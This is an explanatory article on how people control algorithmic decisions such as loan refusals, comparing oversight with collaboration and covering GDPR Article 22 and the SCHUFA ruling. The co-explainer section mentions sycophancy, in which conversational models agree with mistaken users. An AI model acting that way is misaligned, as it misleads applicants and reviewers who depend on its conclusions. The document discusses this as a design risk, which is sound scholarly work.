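# Oversight or Collaboration: Human Control over Algorithmic Decisions and Dialogue with Explainable Systems

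## Two ways for people to control an algorithmic decision

An algorithmic decision is a decision about a person or case that a computer model makes or recommends. Lenders use credit models to grant or refuse loans, welfare agencies use risk models to select claims for investigation, child protection offices use them to sort incoming reports, and some universities have tried them on applications. A person is usually still involved, such as a loan officer who reads the score or a caseworker who opens the file. That alone does not put the decision under human control, because an officer who accepts every score without question has little influence on the decision.

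A person controls an algorithmic decision only if they can notice that an output is wrong or unfair and act to change what happens. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary framework, describes the same two requirements as understanding when to act and having the causal influence to do so. A clerk who spots an error but cannot change the file does not control the decision, and neither does a manager who can overturn any decision but never learns which ones are wrong. Researchers and lawmakers mainly describe two ways for people to meet both requirements, oversight and collaboration.

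### Oversight and collaboration

Under oversight, a person monitors a system's outputs and can stop, reject or overrule them. Under collaboration, the person and the system both contribute reasons or partial judgments to a single decision, regardless of who has the final say.

A loan officer could oversee a credit model or collaborate with it. Under oversight, the model scores an application and recommends refusal, and the officer accepts or overturns the recommendation. Under collaboration, the officer might start with a view of the applicant, and the system might list the factors that point the other way. The officer might then reply that one of those factors is based on a clerical error, and the system would recalculate.

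| | Oversight | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| When the person enters | Once the system has an output: on every case, on exceptions, or at periodic reviews | While the decision is still open |
| What passes between them | An output, perhaps with an explanation, in one direction; approval, rejection or a correction in the other | Reasons, evidence and partial judgments in both directions |
| Who has final authority | Usually the overseer, sometimes a superior to whom the overseer refers the case | Usually a person, though the definition leaves this open |
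| Who answers for the result | The overseer and the organization that runs the system | The person who signs off and the organization, though it is harder to trace who contributed what |

Overseers get involved at different points. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the field's common labels: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Approving every case gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and under a heavy caseload it turns into rubber-stamping. Aggregate review can handle large volumes but catches harm to individuals late.

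Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial metaphor with a causal test of whether the system would still produce a decision without the person. If it would not, the person is a "gate". If it would, the person is a "switch" that can redirect it. Baum and Laux reserve the term human oversight for the switch, and only where the person is prepared and able to intervene. Someone who has to click "approve" on every case, and does so without thinking, is a gate and does not exercise oversight. An officer who approves each refusal while also watching the model for faults holds both roles. Baum and Laux regard that as a design problem, because a person who helps to run a process finds it hard to keep a critical distance from it. On the broader definition, such an officer counts as an overseer, provided the monitoring is genuine and a rejection takes effect.

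These labels don't show whether the person and the system exchange reasons. Baum and Laux treat the relation between the two kinds of thinking separately. Their example of thinking side by side is a judge who receives a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend and weighs it together with the law, the facts of the case and an impression of the person. Both judgments contribute to the judge's sentence, so this is collaboration, but of the most minimal kind, because the judge's reasoning doesn't go back to the tool and the tool cannot respond to an objection. Their example at the other extreme is a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display and could not form the same judgment without it. A dialogue about a loan falls between the two, since the officer could reach a view alone but has to present it to the system and consider the reply.

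### Who has the last word

Advocates of collaboration mostly want people to keep the final say. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) makes "Human-led Ultimate Control" the first principle of its framework and calls for people to be able to override the system whenever necessary. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) defines teaming as people and AI agents working interdependently toward shared objectives. The software points out hidden assumptions and inconsistencies, while people set the goals and sign off on consequential decisions. A loan officer who argues with a credit model for ten minutes before refusing a loan exercises final authority just as fully as one who only glances at the score. The difference is in what each officer knows when deciding, and whether the system has responded to the officer's reasons.

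*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), a survey study of public attitudes, describes a spectrum from full human control to full autonomy, with AI-assisted human decisions and AI decisions under human oversight in between. This common picture of a single scale can mislead because it sorts arrangements only by how much the person decides. A system that assists a human decision sits at the same point whether it offers only a number or a long exchange.

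People remain responsible under both oversight and collaboration, because software cannot bear responsibility, but each arrangement blurs that responsibility differently. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave a person responsible for a harm they had no means to prevent. Collaboration risks diffusing responsibility, which Gonzalez and colleagues list among the results of deploying AI without a clear theory of how people should work with it. After a long exchange with the system, an officer may be unable to say which part of the decision was their own.

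Some researchers object to the word "collaboration". McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, quotes a 2023 argument by Sarkar that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". McCarthy also describes the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's preference for calling AI a "supertool" because he thinks talk of teammates diminishes human responsibility. Critics of these objections reply that a partner on an interdependent task need not resemble a human being, and some consider teams of people and dogs a better comparison. McCarthy leans toward the teammate metaphor. The narrower definition of collaboration avoids most of this dispute because it requires only that the system contribute a reason or a partial judgment. Unlike a hammer, a credit model does this for every application.

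### Licklider's partner and Sheridan's supervisor

The idea of collaboration goes back to the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who complained in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that the computers of the day could solve only problems that somebody had fully formulated beforehand. He imagined a commander who formulates a battle problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and receives the results of 47 seconds of calculation next week, after the battle has ended. Licklider wanted to think with a computer as one does "with a colleague whose competence supplements your own", by trial and error, with the machine revealing flaws in the reasoning.

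Licklider had little evidence that such a partnership was needed. In 1957 he kept a record of his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, plotting graphs or converting figures. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate. His division of the work matters more for the later debate. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results. The computer would do the routine work and some elementary evaluation, in which it would have "a clearly secondary status". In the founding text of collaboration, then, the person kept final authority, at least for what Licklider called the early years. He conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain in most of its functions and thought of the partnership as a long interim.

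*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of sixty years of this work, contrasts Licklider with the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose 1962 program for "augmenting human intellect" treated the computer as part of an environment that the person controls. Tong sees the current debate over tools and teammates as a continuation of that difference. The difference is less clear in the original texts, because Licklider also kept much under human control.

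Oversight comes from a different field, the engineering of remote and automatic machines. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied operators of equipment such as undersea manipulators, who gave a computer intermittent instructions because they could not steer every movement. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, defined supervisory control as a person interpreting events with a computer's aid and setting subgoals that a computer then pursues automatically. Sheridan's short later statement, *Automation*, divided the supervisor's job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

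*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves. At level 6 it acts unless the person stops it in time, and at level 10 it decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. The levels differ in who chooses and who acts. No level describes a person telling the computer why its choice is wrong.

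Sheridan treated the exchange of questions and advice as separate from supervisory control. His 1984 diagrams show commands going from the operator to the machine and measurements coming back, with separate arrows for questions to a "decision aid" and its answers. He said that the early decision aids, built for medical diagnosis or geological prospecting, were not supervisory control systems, though he expected designers to combine the two in places such as nuclear power plants. By that division, a credit score is a decision aid because it informs a choice but carries out no instructions. Later writers extended the supervisor's role to cover such aids, and Gaube and colleagues' definition of oversight includes medical and judicial decisions as well as self-driving vehicles.

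Tsamados and colleagues describe supervision as "negative control", in which the person steps in to correct the system when something goes wrong. Teaming allows "positive control", in which the person contributes to the system's behavior throughout. They draw their examples from defense and prefer positive control for large general-purpose models, whose outputs are hard to predict and which people steer by typing instructions. A credit formula that returns the same score for the same file presents fewer of these difficulties.

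### The person who decides and the person decided about

So far, "the person" has meant the decision-maker who uses the system, such as a loan officer, caseworker or judge. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Control by one does not guarantee control by the other. A loan officer may have full power to question and overrule a model while the applicant receives only a one-line letter.

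Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that research on human oversight has usually centered on the professional who operates the system, and has neglected whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the judgment. Ji bases this on five works, most of them about how people use algorithmic advice. The claim describes that line of research fairly but the whole field less well, since other researchers have long studied what a refused applicant can do. Ji's point still applies to dialogue with a system, because a conversation that helps an officer decide may never reach the applicant.

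### Two explanations of one refused loan

An officer and an applicant both need some explanation of how the output was produced. An invented credit score illustrates the two most common forms. Every applicant starts at 50 points. One applicant's income adds 10 points, their credit history adds 4, and their two missed payments subtract 12 each. The lender grants a loan at 45 points or more.

50 + 10 + 4 − 12 − 12 = 40

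The applicant falls 5 points short, and the model recommends refusal.

A feature attribution lists how much each input raised or lowered the output: income +10, credit history +4, missed payments −24. If the score is a plain sum, this list is the calculation itself. Many models are not plain sums, and in those the effect of a missed payment may depend on income. SHAP, a common method for such models, measures how the output changes as each input becomes known and averages that change over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. The resulting contributions add up to the difference between a baseline and the actual output. This averaging can hide how the inputs worked together in a particular case. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output, and the attribution above is perfectly faithful only because the model is a plain sum.

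A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. With one fewer missed payment, the score would have been 52 and the lender would have granted the loan. This explanation is shorter than the attribution and answers the question a refused applicant is likely to ask. But it leaves out more, including income, although an income worth 15 points instead of 10 would have brought the score to exactly 45. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once, so whoever chooses one decides which factors the applicant hears about.

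A true counterfactual also doesn't always give people something they can do. The applicant cannot go back and make a payment on time. Recourse means the changes decision subjects can make to their own situation to get a different decision, such as paying off an outstanding loan. Ji describes how researchers on recourse moved from identifying nearby alternatives to asking whether a person could reach them.

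Recourse also takes the decision as correct and asks the applicant to adapt. Contestability means that a person can challenge a decision on stated grounds and have somebody correct it. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) presents the two as counterparts. A person seeking recourse tries to change the facts that led to refusal, while a person contesting the decision argues that the lender misjudged those facts and that the applicant would have repaid. An applicant might object, for instance, that the model marked them down for living in a neighborhood where many loans default. One kind of evidence for such a challenge is that other models, equally well supported by theory and data, give the same applicant a different result. The attribution and the counterfactual don't provide this evidence, because they only describe how the model arrived at 40, the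 result the applicant believes is wrong.

A conversational explanation, which answers a person's questions over several turns, can at least let the applicant or the officer ask for more than the first answer contained. But a challenge based on those answers can change only what the system and the lender allow.

### What a challenge can change

Suppose the applicant shows that both missed payments fell within a single hospital stay and argues that they should count as one missed payment. That argument could change four things.

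It could change this decision. The officer grants the loan, but the score stays at 40 and the model still treats the hospital stay as two failures to pay. The loan may be all that matters to the applicant, and an ordinary power to overrule the model is enough for the officer to grant it.

The argument could also change the system's reasoning on this case. The officer enters the correction, the system counts one missed payment, the score becomes 52 and the recommendation changes to approval. The file now contains a reason that a manager or an auditor can read and test, whereas an override might have recorded only that the refusal was overturned. Unlike a plain veto, this requires a system that can accept such a reason and recompute.

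The lender might go further and change the model for later cases, so that payments missed during one emergency count once for everybody. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many cases and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system. The person who complained may well see no benefit. Baum and Laux observe that when a periodic review corrects a system after a decision, the correction affects later decisions but not that one.

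Finally, the complaint could affect whether the lender uses the system at all. If enough cases show that the score treats illness as unwillingness to pay, the lender may withdraw it, or a regulator may order the lender to do so. Loan officers seldom have that power, and an applicant acting alone has even less. Applicants generally need a court, a regulator or many other complainants to get a system withdrawn.

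### Following the system too readily

All four depend on somebody objecting, but people who work with a usually reliable system often don't. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is following the system when it is right and one's own judgment when the system is wrong. Experts can also over-rely on a system. In a 2020 experiment that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

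An officer who overruled every recommendation would avoid over-reliance but would still not be relying on the system appropriately. In lending, over-reliance and under-reliance are also hard to tell apart afterwards, because a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Experimenters avoid this problem by using cases whose right answer they already know, and some score the two parts of appropriate reliance separately, as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

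## Arguments for oversight and for collaboration

Proposals on both sides start from the same problem, an officer who is nominally in charge but approves whatever the system recommends. Supporters of oversight try to specify what the officer needs in order to notice and stop a bad output. Supporters of collaboration want the officer to be able to question the system and the system to be able to respond.

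### Four conditions for effective oversight

In the summer of 2025, researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany to work out when human oversight succeeds. In the seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues judge oversight by whether it sufficiently reduces risks, which is its purpose. One of the seminar's working groups called oversight the last layer of risk mitigation, heavily dependent on the safeguards before it. How well oversight works depends on the reviewer's epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions.

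*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives these four conditions from the purpose of oversight. If the purpose is to avert risks, a person can do so reliably only when some available action would avert the risk (causal power), they know that the risk exists and which action would help (epistemic access), they can decide on that action and carry it out (self-control), and they want to (fitting intentions). A reviewer can meet any three of these conditions and still lack the fourth.

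An officer lacks causal power when their objection changes nothing, for example when a "reject" button sends refusals to a queue nobody reads. Sterz and colleagues call such controls "pseudo-options" and give the example of a stop button that doesn't work. An option available for only a fraction of a second is little better. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that scores university applications it may be enough that the reviewer can disregard the score and report faults to the provider.

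Epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. An officer who sees a score of 40 but no record of the applicant's hospital stay lacks this access. An officer who has the whole file but reads it after seeing the score may lack it too. Sterz and colleagues illustrate this anchoring effect with a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and then pays more attention to the facts that fit it. Making reviewers reach their own view before the system shows its output seems to reduce anchoring, though people like such systems less.

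Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow through with it. A reviewer can lose it because they are exhausted or because the job is so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which almost nothing happens. If that person is conscientious and well trained, the fault lies in the design of the job, and telling them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help.

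Intentions fail most obviously when the reviewer is malicious, like a racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of color highly. In a more ordinary workplace case, a personnel manager who must invite only the strongest candidates and also guard against unfairness may find that the second duty requires inviting people who look weaker on paper. A rule that reviewers must write a report after every override can also discourage them from overriding outputs they believe are wrong. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of reviewers' work, concedes that designers may be unable to prevent ill will but suggests that more satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

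Institutions often assume that human reviewers know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions. A briefing on human oversight by the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), lists these among its examples of mistaken assumptions.

Sterz and colleagues also sort sixteen factors by the conditions they usually help or hinder. Training can improve all four conditions, while making the system easier to understand, which is the aim of explainable AI, improves only epistemic access. On this account, adding explanations to a lender's credit model does not help an officer who has no time, authority or reason to object.

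### Responsible reviewers and effective ones

The four conditions have a moral consequence. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together what makes a person morally responsible for something. They summarize the result as a formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

An officer whose override button doesn't work is therefore neither effective nor to blame. An officer who knows that a refusal is unfair, could stop it, and doesn't care is fully to blame but still ineffective. Two people can share responsibility for the same risk if both meet the conditions. Sterz and colleagues warn against reading this as a legal test, because legal definitions of responsibility differ between fields and countries.

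*Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support. In its study of people overseeing a drone that crashed, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one. These results concern how responsible people feel, and the study didn't test whether reviewers who meet all four conditions prevent more harm.

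The conditions are also hard to test in that sense because they use the word "sufficient". Epistemic access is sufficient when the reviewer knows enough to avert the risk, so whenever a reviewer misses an error, one can conclude afterwards that their access was insufficient. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is deliberate because different settings require different amounts, and they leave open how effective oversight must be. The legal working group at Dagstuhl thought that setting any such threshold requires a normative judgment. The conditions are most useful for diagnosing why a particular arrangement fails, but they don't replace measuring whether it reduces harm.

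Measuring reviewers' performance matters because they can add errors as well as remove them. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which reviewers must spot bad outputs using cues that may be missing, hard to notice or easy to misread. Suppose a credit model makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them are wrong. An officer catches 16 of the 20 but also overturns 98 of the 980 correct ones.

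Errors without the officer: 20

Errors with the officer: 4 + 98 = 102

The officer catches 80 percent of the model's mistakes but makes the overall results five times worse. To reduce the total number of errors at that detection rate, the officer would have to wrongly overturn fewer than 16 of the 980 correct recommendations, about 1.6 percent. The numbers are invented, and this comparison treats all errors as equally harmful. If an unfair refusal does far more damage than a bad loan, the officer can wrongly turn more correct refusals into loans and still reduce the total harm.

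Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of ambition for oversight. A person may take over when the system fails, detect and override individual errors, or work with the system so that together they do better than either would alone. Many advocates of collaboration also pursue this last goal, called complementarity. Gaube and colleagues add that reviewers need expertise to judge a system but get out of practice over time when the system does the work, so an organization that relies on oversight has to invest in maintaining its reviewers' skills.

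### Outputs built for checking

A reviewer who has to redo the system's work to judge it might as well have done the work alone. Zhu, Lu and Ding, in a 2025 preprint later published in *AI and Ethics*, propose to avoid this by exploiting what they call the solve-verify asymmetry, the fact that an answer can take much more effort to produce than to check. Filling in a sudoku may take an hour, while confirming that a completed grid obeys the rules takes a minute. If designers shape outputs to be easy to check, one person can review much more without rubber-stamping.

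Zhu and colleagues give the system "operative agency", meaning that it carries out the task in its own way, while the person has "evaluative agency", the capacity to verify the result, steer it or replace it. The system supports the person with information such as a structured rationale, a statement of which policy it applied, a signal of its confidence, and materials for an appeal. It also has circuit breakers.

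SafeAIPro's *AI human oversight*, a practitioner's summary of the preprint, illustrates the check with a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system. The doctor checks whether the stated symptoms and cited literature support the conclusion, and looks at the record of the data the system used, without repeating the analysis. That record might show that the system relied on a two-year-old blood test although the patient's chart contained a newer one. A loan officer could similarly check in a minute whether the two missed payments are in the file and whether the lender's policy gives them any weight.

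SafeAIPro notes that some systems quickly generate answers that take a person a long time to fact-check or review for bias. According to MIT Sloan, organizations have so far adopted AI mainly where people can check outputs quickly, as with summaries, images and code, but checking will become harder and often slower as systems take on longer and riskier tasks. Some companies now use AI to check AI, which researchers quoted by MIT Sloan call a "tempting shortcut".

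Algorithmic decisions about people pose a further problem for Zhu and colleagues, because some rest on forecasts. A reviewer can check the reasoning behind a forecast and its inputs, such as an applicant's two missed payments, but nobody can verify on the day of the decision that the applicant would have defaulted. Building outputs for checking therefore suits decisions that apply stated rules, such as eligibility for a benefit, better than decisions that rest on a forecast.

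Zhu and colleagues take a more contentious position on explanation. They hold that a system need not reveal how it reached an output, and that an explanation is good enough, and often preferable, if it agrees with external criteria and expert understanding. They call this "external reasoning faithfulness". SafeAIPro gives "plausibility" as another name for it, which is more accurate because an explanation can meet this standard without describing what produced the output. Suppose a credit model marks an applicant down for living in a poor neighborhood but gives the applicant's missed payments as the reason. A loan officer checks that reason against the file and the policy, finds it sound, and approves the refusal.

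Zhu and colleagues have an answer for the individual case, since a refusal that the policy justifies is justified however the system reached it. Tracing the internal workings of a large model also may not be feasible. But the neighborhood effect would still change the decision for other applicants close to the threshold, and reviewing plausible reasons one file at a time would not reveal it. Detecting it requires comparing outcomes across many applicants.

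Zhu and colleagues want a sharp boundary between the two roles. According to SafeAIPro, they argue that designers should decide in advance when control passes to a person, log each handover, and otherwise leave the system alone, because blurred roles diffuse accountability. Advocates of collaboration tend to think the useful work happens where the roles overlap.

### Co-explainers

*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) develops that view, arguing that many harms come from breakdowns in how people and AI work together, such as relying on the system too much or having no way to contest it, even when the model predicts well. The paper sorts 50 documented or discussed harms into six overlapping groups and concludes that a single fixed explanation does little about most of them. In its example, a refused loan applicant should get more than a list of weighted factors and should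 be able to ask "what if" questions, compare cases, and learn how to appeal or get a different result next time. A co-explainer is a system that supports this through a repeated cycle of explanation, feedback, update and governance.

The cycle begins with an ordinary explanation, such as a feature attribution, a counterfactual, or a record of where the system's information came from.

A person can give the system feedback by asking why it did not choose another option or by submitting a structured challenge. In an example from Herrera and colleagues, the person writes that an outcome seems unfair to a certain group and asks which features or rules drove it and what would need to change. The system has to treat this as a request for evidence, not as a hint about what the person would like to hear.

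Herrera and colleagues specify that the system updates by adapting how it explains and where it sends contested cases, "rather than adapting its conclusions to match user preferences". It can present more evidence, state its uncertainty, log the challenge, preserve the original output for auditors, and pass the case to a person. They impose this limit because of sycophancy, the tendency of conversational models to agree with users who are mistaken. If the dispute is about values, the system should state its assumptions and refer the question to whoever is institutionally responsible for it.

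When the system cannot or may not reveal something, for example because a vendor keeps the model secret, the institution's governance adds performance dashboards, audit procedures, and explanations suited to each role. The applicant gets plain reasons and next steps, an auditor gets logs and consistency checks across cases, and a regulator gets documents that connect the decision to the applicable rules.

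Researchers have tested only the beginning of this cycle. Herrera and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and others in which experts in manufacturing and medical diagnosis performed better with explainable AI than with an opaque system, but this supports explanations in general, not the cycle. Other researchers have begun to study assistants that explain themselves in conversation, which is relevant to the feedback step. The update and governance steps, and the cycle as a whole, are proposals. Herrera and colleagues call their article a position paper without new empirical findings and say that co-explainers do not mitigate social harms by themselves. They suggest that future evaluations measure whether people's trust becomes better calibrated over time and whether attempts at recourse succeed.

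The proposal also leaves unclear what happens when the person is right. In one passage, co-explainers revise their outputs when users supply counterexamples or corrections, and interactive machine learning lets a system retrain on human critique. In the account of the cycle, however, the conclusion stays fixed while the explanation and the routing change. An applicant who shows that both missed payments fell within one hospital stay has submitted a fact, and a system that could not distinguish facts from preferences would either give in to unfounded objections or ignore valid corrections. On the stricter reading, a human reviewer receives the applicant's argument with a log of the exchange and makes the decision, so the process ends in oversight by a better-informed person. Whether this works depends on the same four conditions, above all on whether the reviewer has the time and authority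 to act on the challenge.

### What researchers have studied as collaboration

Most experiments labeled as collaboration involve much less exchange than a co-explainer would. *Human-AI Collaboration Is Not Very Collaborative Yet*, by Gomez, Cho and colleagues, reviews 105 articles on AI-assisted decisions. In most of the studies, the AI made a recommendation and the person accepted or rejected it, and few studies supported a real back-and-forth.

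By the definitions used here, that arrangement is oversight of individual outputs, or at most the minimal collaboration of a judge who weighs a score with other evidence. Results from such studies, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about dialogue. For instance, if people follow wrong recommendations in a study, we still don't know whether they would do so after asking the system a few questions. Advocates of collaboration can reasonably complain that hardly anyone has tried it, but they can't cite those studies as evidence in its favor.

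### Tool or teammate

The gap between the label "collaboration" and practice supports critics of the term. They often object that it misdescribes a tool, blurs responsibility, and hides the labor behind the software.

Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues against describing AI as a collaborator. To be one, Sarkar says, an AI would have to behave in all important respects as a human collaborator does, and in 2023 it "almost certainly" did not. One reason was that language models learned from text alone and could not connect words to the things they refer to. Sarkar expected this to change, and models trained on images and sound as well as text have since weakened the point. Sarkar also suspects that academics, companies and the media all gain from presenting AI as more than a tool.

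Lending illustrates Shneiderman's worry about responsibility. People on a team share credit and blame, so a loan officer who thinks of the credit model as a teammate may feel that it is partly to blame for a bad refusal, and the lender may find it convenient to agree. By contrast, people don't blame a scalpel for an injury, so the surgeon or the manufacturer has to answer for it.

Sarkar's most original argument is about labor. With ordinary software, the programmer gets credit for the program and the user gets credit for what they make with it. Most AI systems also depend on people who label training data, and these people get neither credit nor much pay. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation that found Kenyan workers earning less than two dollars an hour to label toxic text for ChatGPT's filters, work that left many with lasting mental health problems. A user who "collaborates" with such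 a system is relying on the skill of people like these. Sarkar concludes that human-AI collaboration is "really human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised".

Sarkar's argument fits some algorithmic decisions better than others. A credit model trained on repayment records may have no labelers, because the borrowers' own behavior supplies the labels. A model trained on an admissions committee's past choices fits better because it reproduces earlier reviewers' judgments. A committee that consults it is partly consulting its own past decisions, so the model's agreement is not an independent second opinion.

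Defenders of the teammate view can use the comparison with people and dogs to counter Sarkar's test. They can also reply to Shneiderman that a team need not divide responsibility equally, since a ship's captain is responsible for the whole crew's work.

The practical defense of collaboration is stronger, because thinking about joint work raises more questions. Someone who thinks of a credit model as a tool will ask whether it is accurate, while someone who thinks about joint work will also ask whether the officer knows when to distrust it and whether the applicant can get an answer. Herrera and colleagues describe failures of both these kinds in systems that predict well. But a person can ask those questions without calling the software a teammate, just as engineers study how pilots use instruments without calling the instruments colleagues.

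The tool metaphor is no better than the collaboration metaphor at acknowledging the labor behind AI. By Sarkar's own account, AI does not fit the two-party relationship of toolmaker and tool user, so calling it a tool also leaves out the labelers. Only disclosing who did the work would make their contribution visible. Sarkar grants that people adopted the collaboration metaphor with good intentions, as an alternative to a future in which machines simply replace workers. Shneiderman's objection remains the most relevant to decisions about people, and a lender can meet much of it by stating in advance who is responsible for each decision, whatever it calls the software.

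### A formal account of the human in the loop

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) examines where a person's answers enter a computation, rather than describing AI as a tool or a teammate. It draws on computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve. It treats the AI as a machine and the person as an "oracle", a theoretical device that the machine can consult for answers it cannot work out itself. This gives three kinds of arrangement, which correspond to three standard mathematical objects.

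In trivial monitoring, the machine computes a total function, meaning that it produces an output for every input without help from the person. A manager who watches credit scores appear on a screen but never acts on them changes none of the decisions.

When a person acts once, at the end, the arrangement corresponds to a many-one reduction. The machine turns the case into one question, puts it to the oracle, and returns the oracle's answer unchanged. In symbols, problem A reduces to problem B in this way if there is a computable function f such that

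x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B.

In a lending office, x is the applicant's file, f(x) is the summary and recommendation on the officer's screen, and the decision is the officer's yes or no.

Repeated interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction. The machine can make many queries, base each on earlier answers, and compute with the answers before it produces an output. For example, it might prompt the officer to say whether the applicant's missed payments had a common cause, request the dates of the hospital stay the officer reports, and recalculate.

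The last two differ mathematically. With an oracle that can tell whether any given program will eventually stop, a machine can also find out whether a program will run forever, by asking the oracle and reversing its answer. A many-one reduction must return the answer unchanged, and mathematicians have proved that no computable f gets around this restriction. Repeated interaction can therefore solve problems that a single final answer can't, even with the same oracle. Unlike an oracle, a loan officer can be tired or wrong, but can also open the file and look for information the question left out.

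The classification also separates interaction from final authority. In a Turing reduction, the machine can take the last step by calculating the result from the officer's replies, so an officer could answer ten questions and still not control the decision. Advocates of collaboration who want people to keep the final say have to add a human step at the end.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* finds an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining the outcome technically. The three arrangements suggest why. With trivial monitoring, a record of the computation can in principle account for the whole output, but there is no human act between the model and the applicant for which anyone could be responsible. With a single human action at the end, an explanation of the model covers the recommendation, and the officer has to give reasons for the decision. With repeated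 interaction, there are more human acts for which someone could be responsible, but a feature attribution that describes only the model leaves out much of what produced the result. Explaining such a decision also requires a record of the exchange, which is a practical reason for the logs that both Zhu and Herrera ask for.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* also recommends that the law assign responsibility according to how effective each oversight arrangement is, so that reviewers do not become scapegoats for the many failures outside their control. In the single-action case, the officer answers only the question that f produces. If the summary on the screen omits the hospital stay, and the officer has two minutes and no access to the file, whoever designed the summary and set the workload is more responsible for the refusal than the officer. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026),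 which concerns AI agents that carry out long tasks for their users, divides responsibility in a similar way. Builders determine whether a person can inspect and steer the system's work, while the organizations that deploy it determine whether that person has the time, authority and resources to act on what they find.

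## European and British law on human involvement

Lawmakers have turned some of these ideas into binding rules. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives rights to the person a decision is about. The AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the organizations that build and use them. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions.

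### GDPR Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's example is software that automatically refuses an online credit application. The right does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented.

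When the contract or consent exception applies, the controller (the organization responsible for the data) must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a loan officer studies the file and is free to depart from the score, the applicant has no claim to the article's three rights, and only a weaker claim to the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 guarantees for automated decisions. Lenders therefore have a reason to put a person into the process, and the easiest way is to have an employee click "approve". The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines adopted in 2018, which require the reviewer to have the authority and competence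 to change the decision.

Article 22 gives human involvement two roles. The article does not apply if a person takes a real part before the decision is made, and where it does apply, human intervention afterwards is one of the remedies it provides.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of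 the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the score was itself an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR when lenders rely heavily on the score. The regulation doesn't define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. It also significantly affected applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

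The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give her one because banks generally don't know how the agency calculates a score. She would have rights that she could not exercise against either company.

The Court therefore ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, so SCHUFA's scoring was unlawful unless an exception covered it. The only possible exception was a provision of German law, and the Court left its assessment to the Wiesbaden court, which had serious doubts about it. The Court added that any law allowing such decisions must give people at least the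 rights to human intervention, to express their view and to challenge the decision.

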